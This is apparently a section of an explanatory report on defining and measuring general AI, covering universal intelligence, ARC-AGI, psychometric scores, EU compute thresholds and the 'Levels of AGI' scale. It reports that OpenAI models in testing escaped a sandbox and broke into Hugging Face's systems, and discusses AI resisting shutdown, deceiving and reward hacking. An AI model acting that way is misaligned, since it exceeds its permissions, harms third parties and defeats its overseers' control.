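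Morris and colleagues accept in a footnote that interpretability research may one day supply measures of inner processes that future definitions could use. They also say that risk depends on the interface, the task, the user and how much autonomy people give the system, as well as on its capability. A later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats misuse and misalignment as separate areas of risk. Misuse involves people getting hold of dangerous capabilities, and the proposed defences include security, access restrictions and monitoring. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues something its developers did not intend, so a defender needs evidence about its goals as well as its abilities.

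### Indirect effects of consciousness

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) imagines making an existing AI conscious without changing its intelligence. The AI would be able to do no more than before. He concludes that the threat grows with intelligence, not consciousness, but he allows two indirect exceptions.

Very high intelligence might require the same algorithms as consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats the two as independent in principle, since consciousness is about being and intelligence about doing, but accepts that they occur together in the organisms we know. If very high intelligence did require those algorithms, the most capable systems would all be conscious. Planners would still do better to measure the systems' capabilities directly, because capabilities are easier to test than consciousness.

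The other exception is empathy. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, calls computers without consciousness "sociopaths" and thinks they would be far more dangerous than conscious ones. VanRullen considers consciousness necessary but not sufficient for empathy. Human criminals are conscious, so defenders could not assume that a conscious machine was safe.

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, wants the reverse, AI that provably has no consciousness. Hoel proposes designing networks with as few features as possible that theories of consciousness could apply to. The model for this is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output. An AI that knew it had no experiences would have no self-centred reason to resist being shut down. People would also find it easier to justify retiring it, resetting its memory or putting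 it through hostile tests.

Hoel concedes that such an AI might still resist for unselfish reasons, and that deception, misuse and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) would remain. Russell's point is a further difficulty, because a system can protect itself in order to finish a task without caring about its own welfare. The effect on behaviour also seems to come from what the AI believes about itself, so a conscious AI with the same belief would presumably comply just as readily.

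Nobody can yet say which kind of system a defender has. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers estimated the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. According to Hoel, the latest attempt to combine many theories into one probability gives estimates from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

MIRI compares this question to safety around bears. People can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, although the answer would affect how they ought to treat it. With AI, that treatment could also affect security. If a law or company policy protected systems that might be conscious, operators might not be allowed to delete a compromised model or run it through thousands of simulated attacks. Shutting a model down but keeping its weights would be easier to justify under such a rule than erasing them, but the operator would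 then have to guard the stored copy against theft.

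## How do researchers tell a general system from a narrow one?

A developer can test what a system does without settling whether it has a mind. But any test of generality can include only a sample of the possible tasks, so its result depends on which tasks the testers chose and how much weight they gave to each.

### A score over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing which tasks to count by including every task that a computer could simulate. (Shane Legg also suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence".) They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

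An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment returns an observation and a reward after each action. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

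The formal measure adds up the agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
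- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The sum needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

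Suppose there were only two environments, a button game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) In the button game, the agent earns reward by pressing the left of two buttons. A chess program wins every chess game but never presses the left button. A simple learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, so it scores 0.9 in the button game and 0 at chess.

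| | Button game | Chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2^(−3) = 0.125 | 2^(−10) ≈ 0.001 | |
| Chess program | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | about 0.113 |

The simple learner scores about 115 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a table-keeping learner of this kind, because Deep Blue would fail in even trivial environments. Their measure also gives higher scores to agents that plan ahead. In one of their examples, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide, nothing for climbing and a larger reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will hardly ever climb.

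The toy case also shows that a system could gain a dangerous skill with little change in its score. If the simple learner went on to master chess, its score would rise by less than 1%. Learning to break into a hospital's network would barely raise it either, because that skill presumably takes a long program to describe.

The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, and they expect that number to be small for any reasonable language. But a few bits are enough to change the ranking here. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the button game 10, and the chess program would score higher.

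Nobody can calculate the score for a real system. Finding K would require checking every shorter program to see whether it describes the same environment. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which ones. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a sample of randomly generated programs. This gives a usable number but brings back the problem of choosing a sample.

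Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, there is little reason to give the button game 128 times the weight of chess.

### Learning from little

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to the idea of an absolute scale of generality. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he observes that people find their way well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Human intelligence is specialised, so researchers measuring generality have to specify the range of tasks they mean, and Chollet chose the tasks that matter to people.

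He also argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy it. Given enough built-in knowledge or enough practice data, a system can become excellent at a task and remain unable to learn any other. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains from what it started with and what it was shown. At the centre of his formula is a ratio:

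generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it began. Experience is the relevant new information it received while practising. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is missing from the simplest solution that fits the practice examples. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A system that had stored both examples and used the label of the nearest one would have been right.

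Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs experience of 0.5, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, which makes it half as intelligent on this task. The full measure multiplies this ratio by the skill reached and the value of the task, then averages over the different courses of practice and all tasks in the chosen range.

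Chollet admits that the value of a task is subjective. His formula also defines difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of the shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in hollow squares, for example. The puzzles require only knowledge that psychologists believe people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They use no words or cultural symbols. Every puzzle is different,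 so memorising answers doesn't help.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. People spend about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 on the older puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026 and is the closest of the three to Chollet's definition because it measures how efficiently a player learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper, gives the scoring rule. For each level, the testers divide the number of moves a person needed by the number the AI needed and square the result. An AI that takes 20 moves where a person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes pass the first by luck.

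Scores have risen quickly. ARC Prize (2025) put the best verified commercial model at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system that repeatedly revised its own answers reached 54%, at about $30 a puzzle. By the following summer, the leading models were above 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, they rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
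|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Contest winner (NVARC) | 24.0% | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% | – |

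The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by Alberto, who wrote that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend held. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on the benchmark with a harness that preserves its reasoning. According to ARC Prize, even the earlier GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

It is harder to say how much of this is general ability. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, so that little in the real test is new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the first two tests, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC puzzles use, though the prompt didn't include the code or mention ARC.

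The evidence about the third test is similar but weaker. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. ARC Prize attributes the model's jump in score to better reasoning, and the model did new things, such as translating a game into algebra. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

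The scoring also affects what "human level" means here. ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by people, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished it. Each level's baseline excludes testers who never finished that level, so the standard is higher than an average person's performance. However, the score counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games.

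The tests are still good evidence that the best models can learn something unfamiliar without being told the rules, so defenders can't safely assume that a model will be stuck in a system it has never seen. The tests are weaker evidence about breadth, because all the games share one format.

### Testing machines as psychologists test people

The psychometric approach covers more kinds of ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. They choose the abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, such as touch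 and coordination, and arrange the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
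| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
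| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, mostly outside the subjects that schools examine. It lost all 10 points for storing new memories. It lost 7 for speed because, although it could read, write and calculate quickly, it scored nothing for tasks such as reacting to a signal. It lost 6 each in working memory, retrieval and vision. Four of the retrieval points were for avoiding made-up facts, and neither model earned any of them.

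The total depends heavily on weighting the domains equally. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. It would score 9 points across the two domains, but he doubts that anything unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile with the total.

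Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", workarounds in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. A model that can't store memories may reread a very long record of past work each time, and one that misremembers facts may look them up. This view is reasonable if the aim is to compare a model with a human mind. The distinction matters less to a defender, because an intruder's model that keeps its notes in a file can still continue an attack the next day.

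The test also has no fixed set of questions, only specified tasks and examples, so two graders can mark the same model differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the underlying theory is stable because AI researchers cannot rewrite it, but that adapting human tests to machines, choosing the weights and setting the rules about memory are still matters of judgment. Scores may also mean different things for people and machines. When a person repeats a long list of digits, psychologists can infer something about that person's other abilities, because they have tested many people on both. The same inference may not hold for a machine that repeats any list perfectly.

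GPT-5's 57% score is now old, but the Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original paper's numbers. ARC-AGI results can't easily update the score because those puzzles fall under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 had only 3 points left to gain. A model that solved every puzzle but otherwise matched GPT-5 would score at most 60%, so the two tests could give very different impressions of how general it was.

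Hendrycks and colleagues keep some dangerous abilities separate from the score. They define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure. They note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

### Is there a general factor?

Other researchers examine whether a single ability lies behind the scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same approach to AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

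The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of test scores that captures more of the differences between test-takers than any other. In people, that total typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation. It accounted for 90% among 19 models that had taken the same five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66% across 591 models. They preferred to call the common factor achievement rather than intelligence because the benchmarks mostly reflected acquired knowledge.

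Krakauer then used four of the benchmarks to track how the factor changed over time. It explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the following months and 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. A second factor seemed to separate models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a wide range of facts.

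If the decline is real, it matters for security because a model's general score is becoming a less reliable guide to any particular skill, including dangerous ones. When one factor dominated, a developer could make a fair guess at a model's coding ability from its mathematics score. The decline is uncertain, though, because the last figure comes from only four models. With so few, even unrelated tests would produce a sizeable common factor by chance, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

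The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation, because scores can rise together whether or not the models share a general ability. Later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, they learn from overlapping data, and companies train with the well-known benchmarks in mind. A general factor also describes a group of models. It would be just as strong if every model could do nothing except those five tests, so it cannot establish that any one of them is general.

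### Degrees of generality

Chollet concluded that generality is a spectrum, but people who write rules usually want coarser categories. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose five levels of generality. The lowest is for an agent such as AlphaGo that does a single task, and the highest is for one that can handle the full range of human cognitive tasks. The levels in between depend on how many tasks and fields the agent covers.

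Researchers rate a system's generality, its autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its surroundings on separate scales, because a system can rate high on one and low on another. A driverless taxi, for example, makes more decisions without a person than a chatbot does and can do more immediate physical damage, but it is much less general.

The scale's weakness is that it depends on how assessors count tasks and fields. Translating from French and translating from German could be two tasks or one, and "office work" could be one field or fifty. Two assessors who agree about everything a system can do may still put it on different levels. The levels are best used for rough comparisons and to show that there is a wide range between "narrow" and "general".

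### The legal test in the European Union

Lawmakers need a cutoff rather than a spectrum when legal duties depend on whether a model is general. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Developers of such models must, among other things, document them and publish a summary of their training data. This category is much wider than AGI, since a model can meet the definition while falling far short of a well-educated adult.

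"Significant generality" is too vague on its own for a company to apply, so the European Commission set a numerical threshold in guidelines published in July 2025. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the number on the size of a typical small general model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number the network learns) for each fragment of text, so 10^23 operations would train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion fragments.

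The marker is only indicative, and the guidelines give examples of models that exceed it but remain narrow. A model that only transcribes speech, for instance, produces language and may have taken a lot of computing to train, but it does one job. Models that only sharpen images, play chess or predict the weather are also outside the definition.

A second threshold is a hundred times higher. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, and can adjust the threshold as technology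 changes.

Training compute is useful as a legal test because a company can estimate it before training begins and it does not depend on which questions an examiner asks. But it is only loosely related to the breadth of a model's abilities. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, and a better harness can add abilities without further training.

The test can also miss large models that are narrow and risky. ESM3, a protein model the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the lower marker. It generates proteins, not language or pictures, so it would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. EvolutionaryScale was still concerned enough about misuse to remove data on viruses and toxins before training the version it released openly.

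## What levels have been proposed, and where do today's systems stand?

The European thresholds identify general models and the largest among them, but they don't measure how well a model performs. Several groups have proposed finer levels, most of which compare systems with people. None has an agreed test, so two assessors can accept the same evidence about a model and still place it on different levels. That is roughly what happened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

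### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023 and revised it in 2025. They examined nine earlier definitions of AGI, among them Searle's strong AI and the definition in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. Define AGI by capabilities, not by processes such as humanlike thought or consciousness.
2. Require both generality and performance. A model that attempts any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is broad without being good enough.
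3. Count cognitive tasks and leave physical ones optional. The system must, however, have "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Otherwise a law that kept the system out of workplaces could stop it from counting as AGI.
5. Test tasks that people value in real life, even if a computer can't score them automatically.
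6. Describe a path with several levels instead of a single finish line.

Their table has one column for narrow systems, one for general systems, and a row for each level of performance. From the Competent level up, performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so English writing is rated only against adults who know English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
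|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for a program |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
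| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A system is rated at a general level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The last column is now out of date. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals could write short essays and simple code as well as a median skilled adult, but they were worse at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them only Emerging.

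The levels help settle some disputes about what "AGI" means. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig already counted the language models of 2023 as AGI, a usage that Morris and colleagues match to Emerging AGI. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, three levels higher. People using these two definitions could therefore agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

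A percentile gives a system's rank among people, not the quality of its work. If most skilled accountants would miss a certain kind of forged invoice, a Competent system could miss it too. In a rare skill, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, even a system at the median of skilled adults is dangerous, because few people have the skill. A rating can also overstate what users get. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users did not know how to word their requests.

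The scheme is not a complete test, because it does not list the tasks that count or set the share of them a system must master. Morris and colleagues define a level by performance on "most" tasks, and say that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and a threshold of 95%, for example, would be much stricter than a bare majority.

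### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, by how a person and an AI divide the work. The fourth column of this table shows the kind of system they expected would make each arrangement likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely with | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching on paper | – | – |
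| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | People trust it too much |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | People treat it as a person |
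| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5: Agent | The AI works by itself | Autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment |

A more capable system can be given more autonomy, but the operator still chooses how much. For example, a learner driver needs a car without automation for lessons and the licence test, even where self-driving cars are widely available.

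Developers have moved up this scale faster than the table suggests. Axios (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. This is close to the personal assistant in the bottom row, which Morris and colleagues expected to come with Exceptional AGI. They partly foresaw this, noting that a general system with uneven abilities may warrant more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

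Their highest autonomy level also assumes that the system acts as people intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them. An operator can still grant full autonomy to a system that does neither. According to Axios, it emerged in July 2026 that OpenAI models in testing had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Morris and colleagues had expected the risks below Expert AGI to come mostly from what people do with AI. After this incident, planners can't rely on that expectation. They should check which permissions a system has instead of inferring its autonomy from its level.

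### Rival scales

OpenAI's scale, which became public in 2024, has five stages: chatbots, reasoners (which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate), agents (which act for a user over several days), innovators (which help to invent things) and organisations (which do the work of a whole company). The stages are easy to remember, but they name roles without giving tests for them. The roles are also supposed to arrive in order, but in September 2026 OpenAI's models were producing new mathematics while still failing at a good deal of ordinary computer work.

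The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine separate scales instead of one. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) gives each scale to a human ability, including language, social interaction, problem solving, vision and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth is equivalent to human performance. The OECD put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are out of date, but the format suits systems with uneven abilities because it doesn't average them into one score.

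Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to turn levels into measurements. (The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use.) The scale runs from a fixed office script, AAI-0, to full AGI, AAI-4. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes:

- autonomy
- generality
- planning
- memory
- use of tools
- self-revision
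- coordination with others
- physical action
- accuracy of beliefs about the world
- economic output

The higher levels set minimum scores on most axes, and full AGI requires at least 0.9 for autonomy, generality and planning. Systems must also pass practical trials. To reach AAI-2, a system must keep 80% of its ability for a week while the software around it changes and nobody repairs it. To reach AAI-3, it must find and install a new tool that improves its work, and the improvement must disappear when testers remove the tool.

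An index then combines the ten scores by a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, this means multiplying the scores together and taking the tenth root. A low score pulls the geometric mean down more than it does an ordinary average. For example, a system with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. A single zero makes the index zero.

Chojecki chose this rule to penalise lopsided systems, but it works badly at the bottom of the scale. Systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 score zero for self-revision by definition, so the index is zero for all of them and can't distinguish an office script from an agent that plans and uses tools. The paper bases its placements of present-day systems on synthetic experiments, not on tests of real products.

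### One profile, several verdicts

The rule for combining scores can by itself determine which level a system gets. Suppose a system scores at the 95th, 95th, 95th, 90th, 90th, 85th, 80th, 60th, 40th and 0th percentiles of skilled adults across ten domains. Its mean is 73, and its lowest score is zero. It is at or above the median in eight domains and at or above the 90th percentile in five. Here is how it would rate on the "Levels of AGI" under several reasonable rules.

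| Rule for awarding a level | What the numbers show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The mean must reach it | The mean is 73 | Competent |
| Half the domains must reach it | Five are at 90 or above | Expert |
| More than half must reach it | Six are at 85 or above | Competent |
| Nine in ten must reach it | Nine are at 40 or above | Emerging |
| Every domain must reach it | The lowest is 0 | Emerging at most |
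| The geometric mean must reach it | The geometric mean is 0 | Emerging at most |

The qualifier "at most" is needed because someone at the bottom of the skilled adults may not do better than an unskilled person. Whether the system is rated Competent or Expert depends only on whether "most" includes exactly half.

The geometric mean is the least stable of these rules. If the system improved from the 0th percentile to the 1st in its worst domain, the ordinary mean would stay at about 73, but the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 51, just enough to reach the Competent level.

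It also matters which domain has the zero. Few people would mind a zero for recognising a tune, but a zero for learning new skills seems to rule the system out as AGI under Morris and colleagues' third principle, however good the other nine scores are. This case is realistic, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test.

None of the rules in the table depends on which domain each number belongs to. Shuffling the ten numbers among the domains would change none of the verdicts, even though a system at the 95th percentile in finding software flaws needs very different precautions from one at the 0th.

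### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, grades definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute. The paper's five criteria are whether independent people could test the definition, whether it requires breadth that a claimant can't adjust afterwards, whether it states what part autonomy plays, whether it specifies the standard or group of people for comparison, and whether its verdicts stay comparable over time.

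| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Better at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Equal to a well-educated adult in ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
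| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

"Levels of AGI" loses marks on three criteria. It describes what a benchmark should look like but doesn't supply one. Its percentiles must be specified further before an assessor can convert them into levels, and nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. The paper separately notes that a laboratory wrote a scheme that ranks AI systems, and that no outside body certifies the results or hears appeals. It does not treat this as evidence of bias in the ratings.

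These marks seem fair to "Levels of AGI", since the worked example shows how much the missing rules matter. The high mark for testing the ten-domain score is more generous, because that test has no fixed set of questions. One person chose the definitions and gave all the marks, and according to the paper, other graders still need to try the method.

Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The argument could hold only under the first definition in the table. Under the charter's definition, the answer is unclear without evidence about jobs, and the other three definitions do not support the claim. But the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is already out of date. The case against the claim under Chollet's definition rested on low contest scores on ARC-AGI-2, which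 have since risen above 90%, so rejecting the claim under that definition now requires different evidence.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September 3 briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Earlier in the year, according to the trade magazine R&D World, he had said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to still be uneven in its abilities when it arrived, but to meet a minimum standard on almost any intellectual task done on a computer.

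Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the briefing. The Next Web (2026) notes that the same post advertised the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre. Huang's commercial interest does not make the claim false, but he gave no definition that would let anyone check it.

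Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*. According to R&D World, his standard then was a modest one: an agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars before it fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By that standard, AGI came at least five months before Astra, so his September announcement was news only if he had changed his definition.

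ARC Prize had more direct evidence than either man but declined to make the claim. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 meets the efficiency part of that definition within those games. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

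Other experts objected on different grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the Australian magazine Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the question could not be answered yet because nobody has a stable enough definition of AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was close or "sort of" here.

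The AGI Society, which promotes research on general AI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some tests, including Turing's imitation game, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems, such as the stronger internal model that, according to OpenAI, produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. An organisation may therefore have abilities that the model it sells lacks.

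The consultancy Forrester concluded that AGI has arrived because it applied its own criteria, written in 2025. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses four stages, of which "competent" is the lowest. Forrester credits Astra with building tools, learning that lasts for one session, and a weak ability to collaborate. Forrester's "competent" AGI need only work within a specific domain under close supervision, whereas Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A buyer who took Forrester's term in Morris and colleagues' sense would expect the system to handle a far wider range of tasks than Forrester claims.

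### Long tasks and hard mathematics

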